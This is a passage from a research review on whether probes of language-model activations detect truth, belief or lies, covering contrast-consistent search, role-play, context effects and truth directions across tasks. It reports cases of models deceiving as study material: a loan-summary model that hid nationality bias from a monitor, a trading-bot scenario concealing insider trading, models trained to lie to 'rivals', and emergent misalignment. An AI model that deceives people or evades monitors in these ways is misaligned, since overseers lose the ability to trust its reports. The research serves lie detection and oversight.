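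Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that consistency alone cannot single out truth. For any property P, the probability that a sentence is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1, so a probe might satisfy consistency by reading "true and commonly believed". This argument has a gap, because contrast-consistent search applies the same probe to a statement and its negation. If few people believe a true statement, neither it nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. A probe that read this property would give both a probability of 0 and incur the maximum consistency penalty.

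Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, give a proof that doesn't have this gap. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, and let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency and confidence terms are then

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

Suppose h is 1 if the question is about an animal and 0 otherwise. The confidence term is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. No probe can have a lower loss, yet this one only detects whether the question is about an animal.

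| Question | Correct answer | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Are snakes mammals? | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Is Paris in France? | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Is Paris in Kenya? | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

The loss is perfect and half of the answers are wrong.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. If a probe gives the two versions of a question 0.9 and 0.2, replacing each p with 1 − p gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases. The confidence term changes, but only because the original formula favors low probabilities for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues correct the term to measure how close either probability comes to 0 or 1, and the corrected term is the same in both cases. Flipping the answers to any set of questions therefore produces another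 probe with an identical loss, even if its answers are completely different.

Both theorems are about probes that could exist, but they don't show that a linear probe can compute h from a real model's activations or that training would find it. Consistency rules out the simplest case, in which a property of the question shifts the activations for "Yes" and "No" by the same amount. A linear probe's two scores would then rise or fall together, whereas the loss requires them to be opposite. For a linear probe to satisfy the loss by reading the property, the activations would have to encode it in combination with the answer.

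### Random words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues found that probes sometimes read correlates of truth. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative. A random half of the prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". Both versions of a question got the same word. They tested contrast-consistent search and two standard methods that ignore consistency, principal component analysis and k-means. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters. They ran each method 50 times with different random seeds.

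All three methods identified the sentiment of the reviews well when the prompts did not have "Banana" or "Shed" added at the end. Adding these words reduced accuracy on sentiment to 50%. Principal component analysis and k-means mostly sorted the prompts by final word instead. Contrast-consistent search gave mixed results, but a substantial number of its runs predicted the word with 100% accuracy. A plot of the activations still showed a grouping by sentiment, but it was less prominent than the grouping by added word.

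Examples in real datasets don't end with random fruit names, so the next experiment inserted an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and added at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. All three methods then predicted Alice's stated opinion and did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. A version of the T5 model that Google had trained to follow instructions was more resistant and showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

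The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once for Alice and once for the answer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the two words match. This simpler feature explains the result as well as Alice's belief does.

Another experiment avoids this problem because Alice gives no opinion on the test question. The task is to choose the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt show that Alice dislikes capitalism and answers wrongly whenever the topic is a company. On company texts, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the correct topic, and the instruction-trained T5 did not show this effect. The evidence is weaker than the "Banana" result, but the failure is more realistic.

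Consistency seems to contribute little to the successes of contrast-consistent search either. The method and principal component analysis agreed on more questions than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Emmons had already calculated from Burns and colleagues' figures that principal component analysis was 97–98% as effective as contrast-consistent search.

Burns has suggested that only a few features could be mistaken for truth, so researchers could list them and identify which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own, so stricter consistency conditions wouldn't necessarily exclude them. The experiments with Alice only partly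 support this conjecture, but if it is right, it applies to any method that relies on consistency.

### How much the argument proves

These results show that a probe's accuracy on one dataset doesn't establish what the probe reads, but they don't show that models lack a representation of truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the difference with a small game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, and the model gave every rival in the test a false answer.

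The true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same with an ally and always opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on allies could be reading either. Tested on rivals, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on allies and rivals together reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still recoverable, and the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide or erase it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, however, and since the bit was in the prompt, it may have read a stored copy of the input rather than anything like a belief.

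The labels also don't determine which property a probe detects. Jayabahu trained another version of Llama-3.1-8B that ended up giving rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. In that model, the probe trained on allies ranked the true bit mostly correctly, with an AUROC of 0.815.

The remedy is data in which truth does not coincide with the other properties a probe might be reading. von Klinski and colleagues call for such training data after finding that many of eight published lie detectors failed when models played characters with false beliefs. Marks and Tegmark ran a test of this kind when they compared truth with text probability, and it ruled out a serious alternative. But each test can rule out only an alternative that someone has thought of. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies Marks and Tegmark's kind of probe to claims that people of a past era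 believed. A second probe, which separates those claims from ones that were false even by the standards of the era, points almost at right angles to the truth probe. The paper still allows that the truth probe may track coherence or likelihood.

Some of the rivals are more plausible than others, but neither the theorems nor the list of eleven properties takes this into account. Next-word training would favor representing how often people assert something, but it is less clear why it would produce a single feature for "true and written in the style of Wikipedia".

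### Whether there are beliefs to find

Some critics go further and say that language models have no beliefs for a probe to read. In 2021, Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", which string words together without any model of the world. Shanahan argued the following year that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences.

Levinstein and Herrmann reject this argument, although they are pessimistic about existing probes. They think it confuses what a system is for with how it works. An investor may care only about profit, but accurate beliefs about companies will help her make more of it. A model trained to predict words might likewise keep track of what is true, for the reason Azaria and Mitchell gave.

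This shows only that models could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann cite work on evolution describing conditions in which forming beliefs gives an organism no advantage, and conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely a question for experiments. Goldstein and Levinstein later defended the possibility against another objection, that memorization and shallow shortcuts fully explain what language models do.

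### Four conditions for a belief

Experiments can't settle the question until researchers agree on what would count as finding a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

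Accuracy means that a probe's outputs should mostly be true on questions whose answers the model ought to know. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. It is sensible to start by assuming that she is right about simple matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and to leave harder topics, such as monetary policy, for later. The accuracy condition is only as reliable as the labels used to test it. Two later disputes about these labels concern whether deception probes score well because they detect deception or the setting in which it occurs, and whether the lies in test sets really are lies.

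Coherence means that a probe's readings fit together logically. The probe should give similar scores to "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", and it should also work on sentences joined by "and". Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, as rebuilt on LLaMA-30b, is accurate on affirmative facts but not coherent, because it gets most answers wrong when "not" is added. On the same model, contrast-consistent search gave a sentence and its negation probabilities that added up to almost exactly 1, but its accuracy was close to chance.

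Uniformity means that one way of reading the activations should work for every subject. If truth pointed one way for cities and the opposite way for numbers, the representation would fail this condition, even if a separate probe worked perfectly for each. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly for practical reasons. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but then nobody would know how to read its beliefs on a new one. They took Marks and Tegmark's finding that affirmative and negated statements can have different truth directions as weak evidence against uniformity. The dispute over whether truth has one direction or many bears on this condition, and also on coherence where it involves negation. Uniformity doesn't require a single direction, since a more complex method could satisfy it by predicting where to look for each kind of sentence. This is one reason to ask whether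 other geometric properties are more informative than a direction.

Under the use criterion, the model should rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrated this with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone who reverses his tips will forecast well using only his advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or buy shares based on them. A probe can likewise be accurate by turning information the model never uses into correct answers.

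Whether a model uses its truth direction is therefore a separate question, which researchers study by intervening on activations. In a hypothetical example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If someone pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and the model recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it uses the representation. Such tests are difficult to design in general, because how a belief affects a model's behavior depends on the model's other goals. True beliefs are useful for both informing and deceiving people, so a model that lies could still have a representation that meets all four conditions.

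## The case that honesty cannot be read from truth alone

Suppose a probe met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and never misread what a model believes. If a chatbot knew that a car had been in a collision, the probe would give the same reading whether the chatbot was about to admit the collision or deny it. To find a lie, a researcher would have to compare the reading with what the chatbot asserted. She would also need to know what the chatbot was trying to achieve to find deception.

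Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the problem as a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they say a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behavior. Someone who knows two of the three can make a reasonable guess at the third. With an animal, observers can usually assume desires such as food and safety, then infer beliefs from actions. With a language model, nobody is sure what desires it has, if any. In a plain conversation its only actions are its words, so observers have little chance of catching it doing something that contradicts them. A perfect truth probe would identify the model's beliefs but not its desires.

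### Reflexes and plans

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. The stick insect is at the bottom because its body misleads predators without the insect doing anything. Conditioned responses come next, and they can be innate or learned. The opossum's response is innate. Playing dead causes a false belief in a predator, but the opossum probably doesn't reason about the predator's mind. A dog learns to whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. Strategic deception is at the top, as when a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe.

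Many models used to test lie detectors may give false answers without trying to make anyone believe them. Earlier researchers fine-tuned a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name was Alice, and it seems unlikely that this model was trying to change what Alice believed. A harder case is a model that summarizes loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides whether to approve them. Its training rewarded favoring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned the concealment, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the task is so narrow, but they say that only further experiments could determine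 which explanation is right.

The proposed experiments change the situation and check whether the behavior changes too. If a dog keeps whining after its owner has clearly stopped being fooled, the whining is probably conditioned. With a model, a researcher can edit the prompt so that a lie would no longer achieve anything. A truth probe can't replace this test, because a reflex and a plan can both produce an answer that the model represents as false. The Alice model might not even represent its answer as false, since its training could have taught it that the name changes which answer is right.

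### Playing a part

Chatbots are trained to be honest by default, so researchers often provoke lies by giving the model a role. One scenario in MASK, the benchmark built by Ren and colleagues, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. After an incident that only the agent knows about, the president asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, which MASK counts as dishonest. But the reply also described the agent snapping to attention and keeping his face calm. Smith and colleagues think these stage directions suggest that the model treated the prompt as a fiction exercise. They have the same doubt about a widely used scenario in which a model playing a trading bot called Alpha can act on an insider tip and hide it from its boss.

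Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. All except Gemma, the smallest, rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts taken from real applications. Because that question invites suspicion, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro the more neutral question of what job the prompt's writer likely had. It often guessed AI safety researcher or AI engineer for MASK prompts, but seldom for real ones. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that neither test shows that a model makes such judgments without being asked.

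Falsehoods can also come from an attempt to follow instructions. An early version of Liars' Bench asked a multiple-choice question about a virus and said that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, while a wrong one would make the project fail. The model had to reply with a single letter. A wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer looked like a lie with a clear motive. But Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which defeats the purpose of deceiving someone. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying the one-letter rule, though they allow that it may have been trying to deceive and was not capable enough to conceal it.

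A perfect truth probe would correctly mark both the agent's reply and Gemma's letter as false, but it would not show whether either model was trying to deceive anyone.

### Prompts that may change the belief

In these examples, the model's words change while its belief supposedly stays the same. Smith and colleagues found a prompt that may change the belief as well. In the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, even after they told it that it could stop role-playing. It identified itself as Gemini again only when given convincing evidence that it was not Qwen, or prompts resembling those used to break a model's safety training. By contrast, after a MASK scenario or a system prompt that told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always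 made it identify itself as Gemini again.

They conclude that the plain prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake. They reject the alternative, that Gemini was simply obeying its system prompt, because the "pretend" version had no such lasting effect. But an obedient model might behave the same way, since calling off the pretense naturally ends an instruction to pretend but not an instruction to be Qwen.

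Either explanation is a problem for a common way of identifying lies, which is to ask a model a question in a neutral setting, ask it again under pressure, and count a contradiction as a lie. If the second prompt changes the model's belief, the model contradicts itself without lying. A probe might help by showing whether the belief changed along with the answer, but only if a disagreement between probe and answer indicates that the model believes something other than what it said.

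### When a probe and an answer disagree

Early studies found that probes were often slightly more accurate than the models' own outputs, and some researchers compared this to lying because the model "knew" better than it said. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined the disagreements one by one in two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the probabilities that the model and a linear probe gave to the correct answer, and sorted the results using cutoffs at one third and two thirds. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

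| Model's probability for the correct answer | Probe's probability for it | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | "deception" |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | confabulation by the model |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | heterogeneity |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | heterogeneity |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | probe error |

Confabulation means that the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe has low confidence. Heterogeneity means that either the model or the probe is right on questions where the other is uncertain. The top row is the only case in which the probe confidently identifies the correct answer and the model contradicts it.

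These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

| | Search-engine questions (BoolQ) | Science exam questions (SciQ) | Factual claims (CREAK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

The case in the top row of the earlier table was rare for both BoolQ and SciQ, although the probe had a clear advantage on SciQ. It was common only for CREAK, where probe errors were also common. GPT-J's own answers to CREAK were no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues suspect a better-worded prompt would have changed the results.

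They attribute much of the probes' success to calibration. A predictor is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, whereas GPT-J's own answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. A probe can therefore look better informed than the model because its confidence better matches how often it is right, even if it has not found a correct answer that the model is withholding.

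The probes were also trained on labeled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. The gains from averaging are further evidence against the idea of a hidden, better answer, because they mean the model's outputs contained information the probe had missed.

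Even in the top row, Liu and colleagues keep "deception" in quotation marks. They consider confident disagreement necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. The models they tested were weak even by 2023 standards and had no reason to lie, so the frequencies are weak evidence about current chatbots. The categories still apply to any detector that treats a mismatch as a lie.

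### What role-play does to the truth reading

In a more recent experiment, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black gave models a reason to say false things by having them play people from the past. They tested whether the probe's truth reading changed with the role. For each of 15 roles, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler, they compared false claims the person would have believed with false claims the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light but rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. If playing Darwin changes what a model believes, the role should raise the probe's truth reading for the aether claim but not for the claim about the Sun.

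They used four methods to give the model a role:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, knowledge and way of speaking.
- Up to 32 questions and answers told the character's life story without giving a name.
- Fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training, a longer process, trained the model on a written account of the character's voice and worldview and then on its own in-character descriptions of itself.

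For comparison, they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. This causes emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly much more widely.

The results are for Llama-3.3-70B. The truth reading is scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. In one test of behavior, a false claim was presented as the model's own statement, followed by the reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, the model was asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

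| Fine-tuning | False claims tested | Rise in truth reading | Defended claim | Reasoned from claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | Believed in the character's era | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | Believed in the character's era | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | Harmful claims, plus ordinary ones as controls | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The 0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

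The model fine-tuned on in-character answers identified as the character 98% of the time. Yet when challenged, it gave up most of the false beliefs of the character's era, often while staying in character. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model, playing Darwin, asserts that the aether fills space, but when challenged says that he is no physicist and shouldn't have sounded so certain. The model hadn't simply become agreeable, since it defended claims that were both true and accepted in the era 65% of the time.

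Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting, life stories and ordinary fine-tuning change what a model says but hardly affect what it represents as true. This conclusion needs qualifying for prompting, which left the ranking of statements fairly stable but not their raw scores. The prompts lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, including obvious truths, and this would affect a detector with a fixed threshold. Scores for claims from the character's era fell by less than scores for other false claims, but Sturgeon and colleagues call this selective shift small because the era's claims remained close to the other falsehoods.

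Training on bad medical advice had a broader effect. The resulting Llama model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, but its truth reading for atrocity denial rose by 0.29. Sturgeon and colleagues measured this rise with a new probe trained on the altered model, because the truth direction had turned by about 55°. With the original direction and scale, the rise was 0.48, so retraining the probe hadn't created it. They suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview.

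Some of their evidence for that distinction is weaker than the rest. The misaligned models also defended ordinary false claims at high rates, which suggests a general stubbornness. The rotation of the truth direction doesn't distinguish the two either, since it had reached about 66° at the same layer after Open Character Training. At that layer, claims from the character's era gained 0.20 relative to other falsehoods with a retrained probe but only 0.04 with the original one, so a developer who kept using the old probe after such training would have missed most of the change.

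This bears on whose beliefs a probe measures. A model playing Darwin might represent what Darwin thinks, what the default assistant thinks and what most people think. Farquhar and colleagues worried that a probe could track any of these. In light role-play, the probe's output seems to track modern fact and to be largely unaffected by the character's beliefs. Open Character Training brings the output somewhat closer to those beliefs, most clearly in Llama-3.3-70B, the larger of the two models that received it.

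### Context without a character

Truth readings can also change when a model just reads something relevant. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, gave four open models statements with and without accompanying text, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. In each case, they instructed the model once to support the statement and once to refute it. One of these replies is true and the other false. Subtracting the activation for the false reply from that for the true one, just before the model begins to write, gives a "truth vector" v for that statement. They then compared the vectors with context (v_c) and without it (v_n):

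cos θ = (v_c · v_n) / (|v_c| |v_n|)

relative magnitude = |v_c|² / |v_n|²

If v_n is (1, 0) and v_c is (1, 1), then θ is 45° and the relative magnitude is 2. Context has turned the vector and moved the true and false replies further apart.

In all four models, the two vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers. They were most closely aligned in the middle layers, around layer 15 in the two larger models, but never pointed in exactly the same direction. The angle was consistently larger when the text contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradictory text turned the vector 13° to 22° further than several kinds of random or unrelated text did. Relative magnitude in that layer ranged from 1.01 to 1.34 across the datasets, though results for the other models were mixed.

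Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a statement would reverse both vectors but leave the angle between them and their relative magnitude unchanged, a limitation of the method that Adarsh and colleagues don't discuss. The method therefore measures how context changes the difference between supporting a claim and refuting it, whether or not the claim is true. Changes in the vectors also weren't consistently related to changes in the output probabilities of the words "True" and "False".

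*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) provides more direct evidence, using three kinds of probe and four models. Context that supported or contradicted a sentence affected its position along the probe's direction, but irrelevant context also had a sizable effect. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's belief once in a neutral setting and assume the result holds in every later conversation.

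### The reply from defenders of probes

Someone who wants to build a lie detector can accept most of this and still see the role-play results as good news. When the model fine-tuned as Darwin asserts that the aether exists, the probe still places the claim nearer the false end. A lie detector needs this kind of disagreement between the probe's reading and the model's assertion, because a reading that always matched what the model said could not catch a lie.

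Smith and colleagues themselves consider a version of this proposal to detect known falsehoods and leave intent aside. Known falsehoods are much easier to produce in experiments than strategic deception. They also point out that a feature separating true from false statements, regardless of who wrote them, would be a useful input to a lie detector. Such a feature might exist even if nothing in the model corresponds to deception as such. A chess program can make many discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another, without any component that represents "discovered attack". Each one may emerge from its search for good moves, and deception could similarly emerge from a model's reasoning.

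A detector of known falsehoods would flag a model playing Darwin or the secret service agent as well as one that is really lying. A developer who can see in the prompt that the user asked for a character may tolerate this. The detector would also miss the true but misleading statements that Berger found. Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model follow-up questions and applying the detector to its answers. If a car dealer's chatbot mentioned only the passed inspection, it could be asked directly about accidents. It would then have to disclose the collision, evade the question or give a false answer that the detector could catch.

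Follow-up questions don't help when the detector's reading has shifted to match what the model says. If Gemini really believes that it is Qwen, the detector is correct not to flag the claim. In the same narrow sense, it is correct not to flag a model that has come to represent atrocity denial as true, although that model may be more dangerous than one that is lying. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that detectors which assume a fixed belief will fail in intermediate cases, where training has only partly shifted the reading. Testing a detector on such cases requires independent evidence of what the model believes, so some researchers now build model organisms and verify their beliefs before testing detectors on them.

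## Is there one truth direction or many?

A detector of known falsehoods has to work on any subject a chatbot discusses, including dates, sums and a patient's symptoms. Developers can't train a probe for every subject, because they don't know in advance what a model will lie about. A probe trained on statements about cities might be enough if models represent truth along one direction for all subjects, but it would be useless for sums and symptoms if each subject has its own direction. Published experiments seem to support both answers, partly because they don't all measure the same thing.

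### Predicting a model's own mistakes

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) argues that models have many truth directions with little in common. Azizian and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from seven datasets: three on general knowledge, two on math, one on reading comprehension and one on biology. Another model marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe to predict the mark from Qwen's activation at the end of the answer.

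The probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets, but for most other combinations of training and test datasets they did much worse than a probe trained on the target task. Probes trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh also did much worse than one trained on the seventh, and a larger classifier with 16 specialized parts did no better.

The probes' weight vectors also differed. Azizian and colleagues compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Most pairs were below 0.5. Two of the general-knowledge probes had a similarity above 0.7, and these transferred well to each other. Across all pairs, the correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.59.

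"Orthogonal" overstates this result. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, while two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Azizian and colleagues also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and found that the probes for most pairs of tasks shared under 15% of their nonzero positions. But when several positions carry the same information, this penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily, so two probes can use different positions to detect the same information.

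These probes may not all predict the same thing. Marks and Tegmark's datasets contain both true and false statements about the same cities, so a probe can't succeed by recognizing which cities the model knows well. When a model answers each question only once, each question has a single label, correct or incorrect, and easy questions tend to be labeled correct. A probe can therefore do well by recognizing easy questions, and what makes a trivia question easy has little to do with what makes a math problem easy. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, treat the truth of a statement given to a model and the correctness of the model's own output as separate research subjects. Azizian and colleagues studied only the model's own output, so their results don't directly contradict Marks and Tegmark's.

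Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, avoided the problem of easy questions by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. They subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged these differences over up to 50 questions. In three of five small models, the directions for science exams, high-school biology and TruthfulQA were all nearly at right angles to one another, with cosines between -0.16 and 0.16. The highest cosine in any model was 0.31. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models have independent directions for different notions of a correct answer.

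Some of their own results count against using angles in this way. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the direction from science exams was nearly at right angles to the one from biology, yet it improved accuracy on biology by 20 percentage points over choosing the answer the model rated most probable. The biology direction did not improve accuracy on biology at all. The dataset provides only 10 to 30 calibration questions per subject, so the biology direction was probably a poor estimate, and its angle to any other direction means little. The comparison with TruthfulQA is more convincing. In the three smallest models, the direction from science exams improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points, while TruthfulQA's own direction improved it by 38 to 45.

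### How far a statement probe reaches

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple factual statements about six topics and tested how far they would transfer. They first checked that the probes weren't creating the pattern. On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The probes must therefore be detecting something the model learned, though this doesn't show that it is truth.

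Next, they trained probes on affirmative statements about each topic and tested them on the negated versions. Success here means only that the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues take this to mean that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to attribute failures on negation to the probes. Alternatively, a weaker model may have a consistent direction that training on affirmative statements alone doesn't find.

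Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements could also distinguish correct from incorrect answers to exam questions. They tested the probes on 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and the probes generally did better than ones trained on MMLU itself. Simple statements may just be cleaner training data, but this result would be hard to explain if the truth direction for exam questions were unrelated to the one for simple statements.

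They then applied a statement probe to the model's own answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions 20 times each, and 55% of its answers were right. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were right, so only about 20% of the rejected answers were right. The truth of a statement and the correctness of a model's own answer therefore have related representations in the activations, at least for trivia. Azizian and colleagues also found good transfer between general-knowledge datasets, and the worst transfer failures involved subjects further from simple facts.

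### Depth, difficulty and instructions

Poulis and colleagues tested how transfer depends on the layer and on how much work it takes to check a statement. They assembled nine sets of statements, taking F0, F1 and F2 from Marks and Tegmark, and ran their main experiments on the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | What the model has to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | Paris is in France. |
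| F1 | one fact, negated | Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | a count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | a count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5 | two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece: … |
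| A1 | one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

A probe trained on F0 was nearly perfect on F0 from layer 4 onward. But on the negated statements of F1, its AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked almost every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, it began to work on both.

Bürger and colleagues' equation predicts this reversal wherever t_P, the direction that flips when a sentence is negated, is longer than the general truth direction, t_G. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along each direction. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, t_G's share grew and t_P's shrank. Poulis and colleagues conclude that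 the two-dimensional pattern occurs at one stage of processing and isn't a permanent feature of how the model represents truth.

This weakens Bao and colleagues' explanation. They examined each model only at the layer that separated true statements from false ones most clearly. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. The model's failures on two topics may therefore have more to do with the choice of layer than with its capability.

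Counting and arithmetic were harder. Probes for F0 to F3 were nearly perfect on their own tasks, but a probe trained and tested on F4, where the list grew from two cities to three, had an AUROC of only about 0.75. The model may not have been counting in F3, because a count of two out of two can be checked like an "and" statement. An F3 probe had an AUROC of about 0.6 on F4, and an A2 probe about 0.65 on A3.

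These failures don't necessarily reveal separate truth directions. Poulis and colleagues label each statement by whether it is actually true, regardless of whether the model can work it out. If the model can't keep a count while reading a sentence, it may not represent whether F4 statements are true, in which case no probe could detect it. The researchers leave the comparison with the model's own performance to future work.

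Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement also produced probes that pointed in very different directions from those trained on bare statements. Arithmetic probes, which had transferred poorly to F0, F1 and F2, now transferred to them almost perfectly but still failed on F3 to F5. A string of random words as long as the question had little effect, and an instruction to read the sentence shifted the directions without producing the same transfer. In the Gemma models, the improvement was clearest for probes trained on F3 to F5 and tested on F0 to F2.

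Asking for a judgment may cause the model to put different subjects on a common scale. But the prompt ends with "Answer:", and the probe reads the last token, just before the model would reply, so the common direction may instead represent the coming "yes" or "no". That direction isn't tied to those exact words, since prompts asking for "true" or "false" gave similar directions.

### Five types of truth and two unusual lies

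In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the conflicting results. They propose that a model has some truth directions that work for every subject, some that work for only one, and others that work for several. A probe trained on one subject can pick up a mixture of these directions, and the ones specific to that subject can make it fail on others.

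They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their statements cover five types of truth.

| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the truth is not wrong. | Telling a jury the truth is wrong. |

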